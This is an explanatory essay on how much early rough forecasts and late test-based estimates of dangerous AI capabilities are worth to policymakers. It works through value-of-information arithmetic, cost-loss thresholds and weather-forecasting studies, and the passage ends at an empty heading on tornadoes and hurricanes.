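# Early rough forecasts and late precise estimates of dangerous AI capabilities: what each is worth to policymakers

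## What is being forecast, and who has to decide?

A dangerous capability is an ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or nobody controlled it. Governments that want to prepare for such an ability can act on a rough forecast, made years before any system has it, or wait for a better estimate from tests on existing systems. The rough forecast leaves more time to prepare but is wrong more often.

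Someone attacking a computer network, for example, has to pick a target, find a weakness in its software, write code that exploits the weakness, and keep access long enough to steal data or break something. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that AI systems were already strong at some of these steps. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system working alone found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software.

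Help with biological weapons works differently, because the AI system does not have to carry out anything itself. The worry is that it gives a novice practical knowledge that people usually gain only by working in a laboratory. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. A novice would still need equipment, regulated materials and manual skill, and some experts think these remain serious obstacles.

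Abilities like these come in degrees, so a forecast has to specify a level. One AI system finished in the top 3% of picoCTF 2025, a hacking contest at high-school level, but then solved none of the challenges in PlaidCTF, a contest for professionals. A prediction that AI "would be able to hack by 2025" could be right or wrong depending on the contest used to judge it.

### Four dates for one event

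Even when the level of capability is settled, people who ask when it will arrive may mean any of four dates. It helps to call the earliest "onset", the date when some AI system first has the capability at that level, and the others "release", "open availability" and "first harmful use".

Onset normally happens inside a developer's laboratory. Leading companies run internal systems more capable than any they offer the public, as Bengio and colleagues note, so onset can occur without any outsider knowing. The decisions that depend on it are mostly the developer's: how closely to guard the model, whom to tell, and which safeguards to build before outsiders get access.

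At release, customers begin using the model through an app or a programming interface. The model stays on computers the developer controls, so the developer can still filter requests and answers, vet customers who want sensitive functions, and close accounts. People who defend networks also have a decision tied to this date. Attackers and defenders can use the same model to find flaws, so defenders who get access before release have a head start on patching them.

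A separate question is when a dangerous capability will become openly available. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set in training that turn an input into an output. Anyone can then download the model, remove its safeguards and run it where no company sees the requests, and nobody can recall it. Bengio and colleagues put the best of these open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests, a delay called open-weight lag. A government that has relied on developers' filters and account checks needs to replace them by that date. If it wants developers to test models more strictly before publishing weights, that rule also has to be in force by then.

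The date of first harmful use is the one the public cares about, and hospitals, police forces and grid operators need to be ready by then. It is also hard to determine. In one unusually clear case, an AI developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models for 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. For most attacks nobody can tell how much AI contributed, and a rise in recorded attacks may only mean that defenders have become better at spotting them.

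The dates need not come in this order, or come at all. If a developer publishes a model's weights on launch day, release and open availability happen together. A thief could steal a model before its release. Public models could have a dangerous ability for years without anyone using it to do mass harm. So two forecasters can agree about everything and still give dates years apart, if one means onset and the other means harm. A minister who mistakes an onset date for the date of harm will conclude that the forecaster raised a false alarm if nothing terrible happens that year.

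### A rough forecast and a late measurement

A coarse forecast is an early estimate of when a dangerous capability will appear, with a wide range or a high error rate. Forecasters make it by extending past trends, or by asking experts and pooling their answers. For example, Bengio and colleagues judge that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down or level off, continue at its present rate, or speed up dramatically if AI systems start to accelerate AI research. A government that has to decide this year on a five-year programme gets this kind of forecast.

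A late estimate is made shortly before or after onset, usually by testing existing models. Testers give a model tasks that resemble parts of an attack, try to get past its safeguards with prompts, or compare how far novices get with its help and with only the internet. Developers make some of their own precautions depend on the results. A late estimate can still be imprecise. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a biological weapon.

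The owner of a house with a water pipe along an outside wall faces the same problem on a small scale. In October, a neighbour who has lived there for thirty years gives the new owner a coarse forecast that the first hard frost will come around 10 December, and in any case before the new year. The late estimate comes from a thermometer by the back door, which at nine o'clock on the night of the frost reads one degree above freezing and is falling. Lead time, the time between a warning and the event, is about two months for the neighbour's forecast and a few hours for the thermometer reading. Response time is the time a protective measure needs from decision to effect. A plumber can insulate the pipe but has no free day for three weeks, while the owner can drain it in ten minutes. However accurate the thermometer is, its warning leaves enough time to drain the pipe but not to have it insulated.

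If the frost comes on 28 December, the neighbour's warning was premature, because he was right about the event but named too early a date. If there is no frost by the new year, the warning was a false alarm, because the event did not arrive within the period he named. If he had said nothing and the thermometer had been broken, the owner would have had a missed onset, which is a frost with no warning. On 15 December, with the pipe insulated and the weather mild, the owner cannot tell whether the warning was premature or a false alarm. The difference matters because after a premature warning the money was only spent a little early, while after a false alarm it bought nothing that winter. Governments will be in the same position whenever a forecast date for an AI capability passes with no sign of the capability.

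### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the government's version of this predicament the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve from month to month, but evidence about their effects takes longer to gather, and a major law takes years to draft, negotiate and bring into force. A government that acts too early may entrench an ineffective or harmful measure. If it waits for conclusive data, it may leave society exposed in the meantime.

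Policymakers could entrench the wrong measure. Some existing rules use the amount of computing power spent on training a model to decide whether special duties apply. This was a fair proxy for capability while larger training runs were the main way to make models better. Developers have since learnt to get better results by letting a model compute for longer each time someone uses it, and a training threshold does not count that extra computation.

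Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but others have taken sides. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites several people who urge caution, including the venture capitalist Martin Casado, who wants governments to hold off until they know the marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to what people can already do without it. *Pitfalls* replies that it is counterproductive to let a lack of evidence delay rules that would make developers more transparent. This argument is hard to fault, but it only covers rules that produce information. It gives no reason to hurry with, say, a ban on publishing weights.

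*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes the bolder claim that losses from delay often multiply while losses from early intervention often only add up, so waiting can lead to losses that are orders of magnitude larger. If this were always true, policymakers would face little dilemma. The claim fits the paper's example of adding guardrails after a worrying interim test, where an unnecessary precaution wastes a little money and convenience. It fits much less well when an early rule becomes entrenched and the losses it causes also compound, which is the case that worries Bengio and colleagues.

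### Collingridge's older dilemma

David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, in *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can still change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so; "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the motor car. In 1908 its makers could easily have altered it, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. The harms are now obvious, but change is hard because so much else depends on the car.

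Dangerous AI capabilities fit this pattern only partly. The harms Collingridge had in mind appear after a technology is widely adopted, whereas testers can check a model for hacking skill before its release. So policymakers can learn more about the harms in advance than they could about the car's in 1908. But they can also lose control of the technology much faster. The car took decades to become hard to change, while a model's weights can't be recalled once they are published.

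Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He thought that people who decide early about a new technology do so in ignorance, without probabilities they can trust, so they cannot sensibly work out which choice has the best expected result. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply and fixed at little expense. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) take this to mean keeping several technical options open, choosing options with low fixed costs when nobody knows what a remedy would cost, and being wary of projects with long lead times, large units and specialised infrastructure, which are slow and expensive to reverse.

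By that standard, offering a model through the developer's own servers does fairly well, since the developer can withdraw access within a day, while publishing the weights does badly. The standard applies equally to government measures. A reporting rule that lapses after three years unless parliament renews it is easier to correct than a permanent one.

Croy objects that staying able to correct mistakes costs money, for monitoring and for options that nobody may ever need. If the mistakes will be rare or trivial, much of that spending is waste. Deciding how much to spend therefore requires prediction, which Collingridge had given up on. A person in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have judged how much to spend on monitoring it either. Croy thinks that prediction comes in degrees, and that many if not most technologies lie somewhere between ignorance and knowledge that arrives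 too late.

That seems the better description of AI. It means a coarse forecast can be useful even if it gets the year wrong, as long as it is good enough to help a government judge how much flexibility is worth paying for. Whether it is good enough depends on its value of information, which is how much better a decision is likely to turn out with the forecast than without it.

### Who decides

AI developers have the most immediate power. They choose what to train, how long to test it, when to release it, with which safeguards, and whether to publish the weights. They also learn things first and keep much of what they know private, sometimes for good commercial reasons. They have an incentive to move quickly, because a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, while much of any harm would fall on people who never bought the product. In 2025,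 twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues describe such efforts as still largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of these practices into law.

Governments, unlike companies, can change the law, spend public money on stronger hospitals and power grids, and negotiate with other states. They also have to deal with any damage from AI, whoever caused it. But many governments see AI as economically and strategically important, and one that believes its rivals are pressing ahead has a reason to be lenient with its own industry.

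Regulators can use only the powers their legislature has given them, and these vary from place to place. China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, disclosure duties and incident reporting, which should give officials more evidence. It is less certain that officials will act on it early. *Lessons from complexity theory* accuses regulators of avoiding the question of how much risk should trigger intervention by putting off decisions until the evidence meets some required standard. Officials are easier to blame for intervening wrongly on thin evidence than for harm caused by waiting, because the mistake is more visible.

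Judges fill the gaps that legislators and regulators leave. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws this lesson from the prosecution of Robert Morris, who released a self-copying program on the early internet in 1988. The network had little formal governance at the time, so the courts applied existing law. But courts mostly act after the damage is done, so they can make little use of any forecast.

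The same warning can give these people different amounts of time to act, because they hear it at different times. A developer may learn of a capability from its own tests months before release. A regulator learns of it when the developer chooses or is required to report it, and a legislature, which needs the longest to act, may learn of it from the news.

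## How is the worth of a forecast calculated?

The value of information is the expected cost of the best decision without the information, minus the expected cost of the best decision with it. An expected cost is the average cost of all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. If a government expects to lose $10 billion by making the best decision it can with what it knows now, but would expect to lose $7 billion if it could consult a forecast first, the forecast is worth $3 billion to it.

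An analyst has to do this calculation before the forecast arrives. She lists everything the forecaster might report, works out the best response to each report, and averages the costs. The 3 billion is an average gain, so a valuable forecast can still turn out to be a false alarm. In any single case, the government may gain far more than 3 billion or waste its money.

Perfect information removes all doubt about whether the event will happen, while imperfect information only makes it look more or less likely. Forecasters can supply only imperfect information years ahead, but the value of perfect information is still worth calculating because it is the most anyone should pay for an imperfect forecast of the same event at the same date. If certainty would save 7 billion, a forecasting programme that costs 8 billion is not worth funding, however good its forecasters are.

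A forecast is worth nothing if the decision would be the same whatever the forecaster reported. Suppose the owner of the outdoor pipe drains it every evening from December to February out of habit. Even a thermometer accurate to a tenth of a degree is worth nothing to him, because he would drain the pipe at any reading.

In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson estimated how much five-day rain forecasts from ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, would save different users. Users whose protection cost about 30% of the loss it prevented got roughly 40% of the savings that perfect forecasts would have given them. Those for whom it cost less than 20% or more than 60% gained nothing from the forecasts, because they did best to protect themselves every day if protection was cheap and never if it was expensive.

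### The action threshold

These percentages determine how probable an event must be for acting to be worth the cost. Suppose a protective measure costs C and avoids a loss of A if the event occurs. Acting costs C for certain, while doing nothing has an expected loss of p × A, where p is the probability of the event. Acting is cheaper when C is less than p × A, which means that p must be greater than the ratio C ÷ A, the action threshold.

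Richardson cites one study that put the ratio at 0.03 for drying raisins and another that put it at 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A council with the second ratio should send out its gritters whenever the chance of ice is above 12.5%. When the chance is only just above that, about seven trips in eight will be unnecessary, but the council is still right to make them. If it waited until ice was more likely than not, its threshold would be four times as high as it should be.

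The threshold depends on the costs of the person deciding, so a forecaster cannot choose it for everyone. Richardson found that forecasts stated as probabilities helped a much wider range of users than yes-or-no forecasts, since each user could apply their own threshold. But this only works if the probabilities are reliable, meaning that ice forms on about 20% of the nights for which the forecaster gives a 20% chance. A weather service can check thousands of old forecasts and correct any bias it finds. No such record exists for the onset of dangerous AI capabilities, so a government has to apply its threshold to probabilities that may be unreliable.

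### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A government believes there is a 10% chance that AI systems able to disable a power grid will appear within five years. If they appear and the government has done nothing, the loss is 100 units. Early preparation costs 10 units, has to start now, and reduces the loss to 20. For simplicity, the government either prepares fully or not at all.

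Early preparation avoids 80 of the 100, so the action threshold is 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5%. The chance of onset is only 10%, so with no further information the government should do nothing, at an expected cost of 10% of 100, or 10. Preparing would have an expected cost of 12, made up of a certain 10 plus 10% of the remaining 20, or 2.

Now suppose forecasters offer a coarse early signal. They raise the alarm 70% of the time when onset is coming and 20% of the time when it is not. In 1,000 situations like this one, onset would occur in 100, and the forecasters would raise the alarm in 70 of those. They would also raise it in 180 of the other 900. Of the 250 alarms, 70 would be correct, so the chance of onset after an alarm is 28%. In the 750 cases without an alarm, onset would occur in 30, or 4%.

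An alarm therefore raises the probability above the 12.5% threshold at which the government prepares, and silence leaves it below. After an alarm, the government prepares, at an expected cost of 10 plus 28% of 20, or 15.6. After silence, it does nothing, at an expected cost of 4. Alarms come a quarter of the time, so the average cost is 0.25 × 15.6 + 0.75 × 4, or 6.9. Without the signal, the expected cost is 10, so the signal is worth 3.1, even though 72% of its alarms are false.

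A quicker calculation gives the same figure. A correct alarm saves 70, because it avoids a loss of 80 at a cost of 10, and this happens 7% of the time. A false alarm wastes 10, and this happens 18% of the time. The savings average 4.9 and the waste averages 1.8, which leaves 3.1.

The alternative is a perfect late signal, such as a test that detects the capability at onset without error. By then the government can only make a late response, which costs 15 and leaves a loss of 70. Its total cost is therefore 85 instead of 100 if onset occurs, and zero if it does not. The expected cost is 8.5, so the perfect signal is worth 1.5, about half as much as the coarse one.

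If the perfect signal came early, the government would prepare only when it needed to. It would pay 30 in the 10% of cases with an onset and nothing otherwise, an expected cost of 3, so the signal would be worth 7. In this example, the coarse signal is worth 3.9 less than that because of its errors, and the late perfect signal is worth 5.5 less because of its delay.

| Information available | Expected cost | Worth |
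|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Perfect late signal | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Coarse early signal | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| Coarse early signal and perfect late signal | 6.45 | 3.55 |
| Perfect early signal | 3 | 7 |

The coarse early signal and the perfect late one are together worth more to a government than either alone, but less than the sum of their separate values. If the government already prepares after early alarms, the late signal helps only with the onsets that the forecasters missed. These make up 3% of all cases, and the late signal saves 15 in each, or 0.45 on average. This brings the total from 3.1 to 3.55. An analyst who valued a forecasting programme and a testing programme separately and added the results would overstate their combined value as 4.6.

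Doing nothing now is less dangerous if a late test is expected, so the government should prepare early only if the chance of onset is above 15.4%, instead of 12.5%. After the alarm in this example, the chance is above both thresholds.

### Why accuracy does not settle it

A perfect signal can be worth less than one whose alarms are mostly false. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes two ways of ranking sources of information. An analyst can calculate what each source is worth for one particular decision, as the example does, or look for a ranking that holds for every decision anyone might face.

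Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took the second route. He called one experiment more informative than another if, in any decision problem, it lets a person achieve every level of risk that the other allows. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) gives a later version, in which one signal ranks above another exactly when every decision-maker prefers it or is indifferent. An equivalent condition, which is much easier to check, is that the lower-ranked signal is a garbled copy of the higher-ranked one, meaning that a person could produce it from the better signal just by adding noise.

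The coarse signal is a garbled copy of the perfect one. Someone who knew whether onset was coming could imitate the forecasters by using a random-number generator to raise the alarm 70% of the time if it was and 20% of the time if it wasn't. She could also ignore the generator and act on what she knew, so she would have every option the forecasters' client has. If both signals arrived on the same day, then, no government would prefer the coarse one. Blackwell showed that this ranking holds whatever probability people assign to onset, so ministers would not have to agree on that first. It also holds for someone who ignores probabilities and only wants to limit the worst case.

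Most pairs of imperfect signals cannot be ranked like this. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that when there are only two possibilities, such as onset or no onset, the comparison depends on the two kinds of error, misses and false alarms. Suppose a more nervous team catches 90% of onsets but raises a false alarm in 50% of the other cases. In the example, its signal is worth 1.8, compared with 3.1 for the first team's. But if early preparation cost 3 instead of 10, the threshold for preparing would fall to 3.75%. The chance of onset is 4% even when the first team stays silent, so the government would prepare whatever that team reported, and its signal would be worth nothing. If the nervous team stayed silent, the chance would be about 2%, and the government could skip preparing. That team's signal would therefore be worth about 0.6.

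Blackwell's ranking is hard to apply to early and late warnings because it assumes that a person has the same options with either signal, and a government that gets the late signal has already lost the option of early preparation. *Comparison of Sequential Experiments* (Greenshtein, 1996) extended the theory to information that arrives in stages. *Comparisons of Sequential Experiments for Additively Separable Problems* (Whitmeyer and Williams, 2024) gave a simple condition for decisions in which a person chooses something in every period and the total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each period. For these decisions, one stream of information is better for everyone only if it is at least as informative in every period.

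Neither the early forecast nor the late test meets this condition. In the first year the government learns something from the forecast and nothing from the test, and by the fifth year it would learn more from the test. Preparing for an AI capability is more complicated than the decisions in this class, since what a government builds in the first year protects it in the fifth. The test still fails the condition, because a source that was better for every decision would have to be better for the simple ones too.

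Whitmeyer and Williams also found that, for the same class of decisions, getting a given signal earlier is always at least as good as getting it later. Accuracy and earliness are therefore each valuable when the other is held fixed, but there is no general rate at which one can be traded for the other. To weigh them, the analyst has to look at the particular decision and its costs.

Someone who will get both signals may still not want the better one first, as Greenshtein discovered. *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals* (Whitmeyer and Williams, 2024) gives a version of his example in which a woman must choose between left and right. She is initially 80% sure that right is correct, but wrongly choosing right would be so bad that she will choose it only if two signals both point that way. One signal is correct three times in four and the other two times in three. If the first signal she sees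 points left, she chooses left at once. If it points right, she pays a small fee to wait for the second.

Her final choice is the same in either order, so only the fee matters. The less accurate signal points right 60% of the time and the more accurate one 65% of the time, so she pays less often if she sees the less accurate one first. The saving is small, but it shows that starting with the most accurate source is not always best for a government.

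### What reverses the ranking

In the worked example, the early signal's advantage depends heavily on the government being able to do little at the last minute. The late response avoids 30 of the 100 units of damage, and each further unit it avoided would add 0.1 to the value of the late signal. If it avoided 46 units, the two signals would be worth the same. If the government had an emergency measure that could halve the damage at the same cost of 15, it should choose the late signal over the early one.

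The early forecasters could also lose their advantage by raising too many false alarms. Each rise of ten percentage points in their false-alarm rate lowers the value of their signal by 0.9. If the rate rises from 20% to about 38%, the early signal is worth no more than the late one. At about 54% it is worth nothing, because the chance of onset after an alarm has fallen to the 12.5% threshold and the government no longer has a reason to respond.

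*The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives a general test for whether a warning system is better than never acting. The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate must exceed a threshold that depends on how common the event is and how much protection costs. With the costs in this example, the threshold is about 1.3. The coarse signal's ratio is 3.5, so it could get a good deal worse and still be of some use. The threshold is higher for rarer events. If the chance of onset were 1% instead of 10%, it would be about 14, and the same forecasts would be useless.

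The calculation so far overstates the value of the late signal by assuming that it is perfect. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), which presents a mathematical model of such testing, treats a test as a lower-bound estimate of what AI systems can do. Testers who see an AI model break into a network know that it has the ability, but if it fails, they may not have found the right way to ask. If the late test missed three onsets in ten, its value would fall from 1.5 to 1.05.

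### What the method leaves out

According to Richardson, this kind of calculation assumes that the user can express every consequence as a number and cares only about the average result over the long run. Both assumptions are doubtful for the worst AI risks. Few people would confidently express the harm of a pandemic as a number, and a country that suffers one cannot recover its losses by repeating the decision many times.

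The value of a forecast depends on the size of the unprepared loss. Suppose ministers disagree only about that size, and early preparation always removes 80% of the loss. If the loss is below about 45, they should not prepare even after an alarm. If it is above about 310, they should prepare even without one. The coarse signal has value only between those figures, so a minister who thinks the loss is 100 has reason to pay something for the forecast, while one who thinks it is 1,000 does not, because she should already be preparing.

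This arithmetic gives some support to preparing against anything terrible enough, but it becomes absurd if nobody limits the size of the estimated loss. With a loss of a million, a government should spend 10 on preparation even if the chance of onset is only one in 80,000. People can always imagine a loss large enough to justify what they already wanted to do. When the loss is that uncertain, ministers would do better to argue openly about how much they are willing to spend than to hide the argument inside an estimate of damages.

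The second assumption can be relaxed. Stephenson studied a hazard that strikes about one day in thirty and costs a tenth as much to prevent as to suffer. For his example warning system, a false-alarm rate of 8% gave the lowest average loss. But when he tried to minimise the losses in an unusually bad month, the best rate was 23%. A user who worries more about ruinous losses than about wasted precautions should therefore tolerate more false alarms than the simple threshold implies. This general point probably applies to AI, but the percentages do not, because his hazard recurs and a given AI capability has its onset only once.

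The worth of a forecast also depends on the starting probability, which experts dispute. In the example the government starts with a 10% chance of onset, but experts disagree about such numbers, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. A sceptic who starts at 3% would be at less than 10% even after an early alarm, which is still below the threshold for preparing. The early forecast is therefore worth nothing to him, though the late test is worth a little. A colleague who starts at 20% would prepare at once without a forecast. The early forecast is worth 2.2 to her because she could avoid the expense of preparing if it raised no alarm, while the late test is worth nothing because she would never wait for it. The two would fund different research, and each choice would be correct given that person's starting probability.

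*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a similar finding from a project that brought people sceptical of AI risk together with people worried about it. The questions that would most inform one group were fairly distinct from those that would most inform the other. Theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics, but a real-world demonstration of dangerous capabilities would change their minds. The top questions for the worried group tended to be about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

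Research of this kind often uses "value of information" to mean how far an answer would move people's beliefs. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (generalists with unusually good forecasting skills) to produce 75 forecasting questions. They then estimated how informative the answers would be about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. An answer that raised a minister's estimate from 1% to 5% would score well on this measure, but it would not change her decision if her threshold for acting were 12.5%.

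Finally, the example assumes that a single government pays for the preparation, suffers the loss and makes the decision, but in practice these may be different parties. Suppose a developer has to pay the full 10 for early preparation but would bear only a fifth of the harm. Preparing would save it 16 if onset occurred, so its threshold for preparing is 62.5%, and it would not act on an alarm that raises the chance of onset to 28%. The forecast is worth 3.1 to society but nothing to the developer that has to act on it. Better forecasting cannot close that gap, but a government could, by making the developer liable for the harm or by paying for the preparation.

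Information can't have negative value to a single decision-maker, because she can always ignore it, but it can do harm when several parties are involved. For example, a company that learns its rival is close to a breakthrough may cut short its own safety tests to keep up. *Quantifying detection rates* raises a related worry, that a race between developers can leave testing underdeveloped or give testers the wrong incentives.

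Each warning is also worth less to a government if hospitals and power companies stop listening after a few false alarms. Roulston and Smith (2004) added this effect to the weather forecaster's model by assuming that the share of users who comply falls as false alarms increase. In their model, the best threshold for issuing a warning was higher than the ratio of cost to loss. Stephenson's argument about extreme losses supports warning more readily instead, so a government has to judge which effect is stronger among the people it needs to persuade.

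## When does an earlier forecast beat a more accurate one?

The government in the worked example had to prepare fully in the first year or make do with an emergency response at the end. Many real decisions can be made in stages. A health ministry can hire ten laboratory staff this year, look at the evidence again next year, and then hire ten more or stop. A policymaker who can keep adjusting like this has less need for an early forecast, because a better one will arrive before she has to make most of her decisions. How much less depends on how hard it is for her to change course and how long a change takes to have an effect.

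### A planner who can keep adjusting

In *Prediction*, the economists Millner and Heyen (2021) used a mathematical model to work out which forecasts such a person should want. Their earlier working paper (Millner and Heyen, 2018) gives the formulas and numerical results.

In every period, a planner chooses a number, X, such as the level of a tax or the size of a stockpile. Each period has a best value of X, called θ, which she learns only afterwards. She loses half the square of the gap between X and θ, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss. She also loses half the square of any change in X from the previous period, multiplied by a number α that is higher when X is harder to change. Changing X by ten units in one period therefore causes a loss of 50α, while ten one-unit changes cause a total loss of 5α. This gives her a reason to want early warning, because she can start sooner and change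 X in smaller steps.

At the end of each period she gets a new forecast for every future period. Millner and Heyen measure a forecast's accuracy by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. They write τ₁ for the precision of a forecast one period ahead, τ₂ for two periods ahead, and so on. This list, the accuracy profile, stays the same over time, but her knowledge of any particular date improves as the date approaches, because the precisions of successive forecasts about it add up. If the periods are years, she gets a forecast of precision τ₅ about conditions five years away, and a year later she gets another, of precision τ₄, about the same date.

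Her best policy is to set X to a weighted average of its present value and the values she expects to be best in each period from now on. The weights on future periods shrink by a constant factor from each period to the next. Suppose α is 3, which Millner and Heyen regard as fairly large because the planner then follows less than a tenth of the variability in θ. Suppose also that each period's losses count for 95% as much as those of the period before. X's present value then gets 58% of the weight, the best value for the current period gets 19%, the next gets 11% and the one after gets 6%. The best value ten periods ahead gets about 0.05%.

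### What each forecast adds

Forecasts help the planner by reducing the variance she still faces when she decides. Millner and Heyen found an exact formula for her expected payoff as a function of the whole accuracy profile. For her next decision, the cost of the remaining uncertainty is proportional to

1/(λ₁ + τ₁) + w/(λ₂ + τ₂) + w²/(λ₃ + τ₃) + …

Here λ₁ is the precision of what she already believed about conditions one period ahead, λ₂ is the same for two periods ahead, and w is a number below one that determines how quickly distant periods lose importance. With α at 3, w is about 0.3. For the decision after that, the cost is proportional to

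1/(λ₂ + τ₂ + τ₁) + w/(λ₃ + τ₃ + τ₂) + w²/(λ₄ + τ₄ + τ₃) + …

The full formula adds up the costs of all later decisions in the same way, discounting each a little more than the last.

The short-range precision τ₁ appears in the first term, which has the most weight, for every decision she makes. The long-range precision τ₁₀ doesn't enter that term until her tenth decision, and by then she has nine newer forecasts of the same date. If her initial belief about a date and a forecast made ten years ahead each have a precision of 1, the forecast halves her variance from 1 to 0.5. But if a forecast with a precision of 9 arrives a year before the date, her variance falls to 0.1 without the early forecast and to about 0.09 with it.

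Anyone who ignores this overlap will overrate long-range forecasts. Millner and Heyen showed this by first valuing a tiny improvement in the forecast at each lead time separately. Distant losses count for less, which favours short-range forecasts. But the planner knows least about the distant future, so a little information removes more variance there, and an early warning lets her spread an adjustment over more periods. If uncertainty grows quickly enough with distance, the value of a tiny improvement keeps rising with lead time. The benefit of spreading the adjustment is fairly modest by itself. With α at 3, a small improvement is worth at most 46% more with unlimited notice than with one period's notice.

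They then took the overlap into account by giving the planner an imaginary budget of precision to divide among all lead times. She put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead, even when the distant future was much more uncertain than the near future. When α was very large, she moved some of it to longer lead times but still put very little beyond ten periods. This exercise compares only the benefits of forecasts and ignores what they cost to produce. An accurate ten-year forecast probably costs far more than an accurate one-year forecast, and it may not be possible at all.

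The planner favoured short-range forecasts even though the model assumes that one large change costs more than ten small steps adding up to the same size, which makes long-range forecasts more valuable. If cost rose only in proportion to the size of the change, short-range forecasts could replace long-range ones completely. The result depends on the forecasts being reasonably informative. In a case that Millner and Heyen regard as unrealistic, where all the forecasts were far less precise than what the planner already believed, she spent more of the budget on long-range forecasts.

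None of this justifies waiting until the last minute, because a period in the model is the gap between one forecast and the next. "One to four periods ahead" therefore means a few days for a weather service and up to four years for a ministry that gets a new assessment once a year.

Planners may also want distant forecasts however inaccurate they are. Millner and Heyen retell a story from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who was a military weather forecaster in the Second World War. Some of his colleagues had to predict the weather a month ahead. Statisticians in the group found these forecasts no better than chance, which convinced the forecasters, and they asked to stop. They were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes".

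### Decisions that come only once

Millner and Heyen make an exception for decisions that people make once, with a fixed delay between the action and its outcome. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the example of a farmer who chooses a crop at the start of the season and cannot change it two months later if the weather turns out badly. However accurate it is, a forecast that arrives after planting cannot help her make that choice.

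*Long Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* reports a trial that measured the value of a forecast before planting. The trial randomly assigned 250 Indian villages to receive forecasts of when the monsoon would start, to receive insurance, or to serve as a control group. Farmers who got better news than they had expected cultivated more land and spent more on it, and those who escaped flooding made higher profits. Farmers who got worse news planted less and turned to other business. Overall, the forecasts raised an index of welfare by 0.06 standard deviations. The gain was small, but a forecast made in August, however accurate, would have come too late to produce it.

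In the model, changing X can be expensive, but the change always takes effect in the same period the planner makes it. This is why the model seems to contradict the worked example, where the government could not postpone early preparation no matter how much it spent. A power grid that takes three years to strengthen is more like the farmer's field than like X.

Whether a measure can wait for better evidence depends more on how long it takes to work than on how much it costs. A government can wait for good evidence before adopting an expensive measure that works within a week, but not before adopting a cheap one that takes five years. Some measures have a large fixed cost, so governments make them in occasional big jumps. Early warning then loses one of its benefits, because moving gradually saves nothing. Millner and Heyen could not solve their model for such costs, but they expect an early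 forecast to be less useful in these cases because the planner has less opportunity to exploit it.

### Snow warnings and car crashes

Local offices of the US National Weather Service issue advisories for snowstorms, blizzards and freezing rain, sometimes two days ahead and sometimes as the snow begins. Anand (2025), in *Does Getting Forecasts Earlier Matter?*, found that earlier advisories reduced vehicle crashes even though they were less accurate. The benefit of additional notice did not shrink as the lead time grew.

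The detailed figures are in Anand's 2023 working paper, *The Value of Forecast Improvements*. He used data from 11 states between 2008 and 2018, covering 1,914,367 county-days (one county on one day), of which 92,537 had an advisory in force. As an example, he reproduces a slightly later advisory, which the Milwaukee office issued at 2:53 p.m. on 4 February 2019. It warned of bad weather from 6 p.m. the next day, so its lead time was about 27 hours.

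The storms that got the longest notice also brought more snow and rain, so Anand compared days within the same county, year and month, and adjusted for the weather that arrived and for errors in the snow forecast. The remaining differences in lead time come partly from chance in how storms develop and partly from the judgement of the forecasters on duty, who treat the official criteria as guidance. If forecasters gave extra notice when they expected especially dangerous roads, the comparison would understate the benefit of longer notice.

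Days with an advisory averaged about 11 crashes per 100,000 people. Each extra hour of notice cut crashes that day by roughly 0.5%, or by about 0.3% in the version of the analysis with the smallest effect. Compared with no notice, a fairly short lead time (25th percentile) reduced crashes by around 8%, and a fairly long one (75th percentile) by around 16%. Errors in the snow forecast at the same percentiles changed the crash rate by less than 4% and less than 5%, respectively. Anand estimates that lead times as a whole saved about $150 million a year in the 11 states, around 15% of the National Weather Service's annual budget.

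The small effect of errors supports only limited conclusions. When forecasters predicted too much snow, crashes rose on that day and the day before but fell on the day after, possibly because road crews had done extra work, so some of the harm from exaggeration may have cancelled out. The errors were also small, a couple of inches of snow in a typical comparison, so we can't infer from them how drivers would respond to an advisory that named the wrong month.

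Anand also looked at how people used the extra notice. In mobile-phone data from 2018, each extra hour reduced visits to shops, offices, schools and other places by 0.19% on the day of the advisory. In Iowa, each extra hour led snowplough crews to spread 1.8% more salt and other solid material, and 2.4% more liquid, the day before.

These responses may not account for the whole benefit. Fewer trips could explain all of it only if the same reduction in trips prevented nearly ten times as many crashes on an advisory day as on an ordinary one. People may also have driven more slowly or allowed more time. Longer notice was not always good. With more than about 30 hours' notice, crashes increased on the day before the storm, probably because people shopped early.

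### Tornadoes and hurricanes

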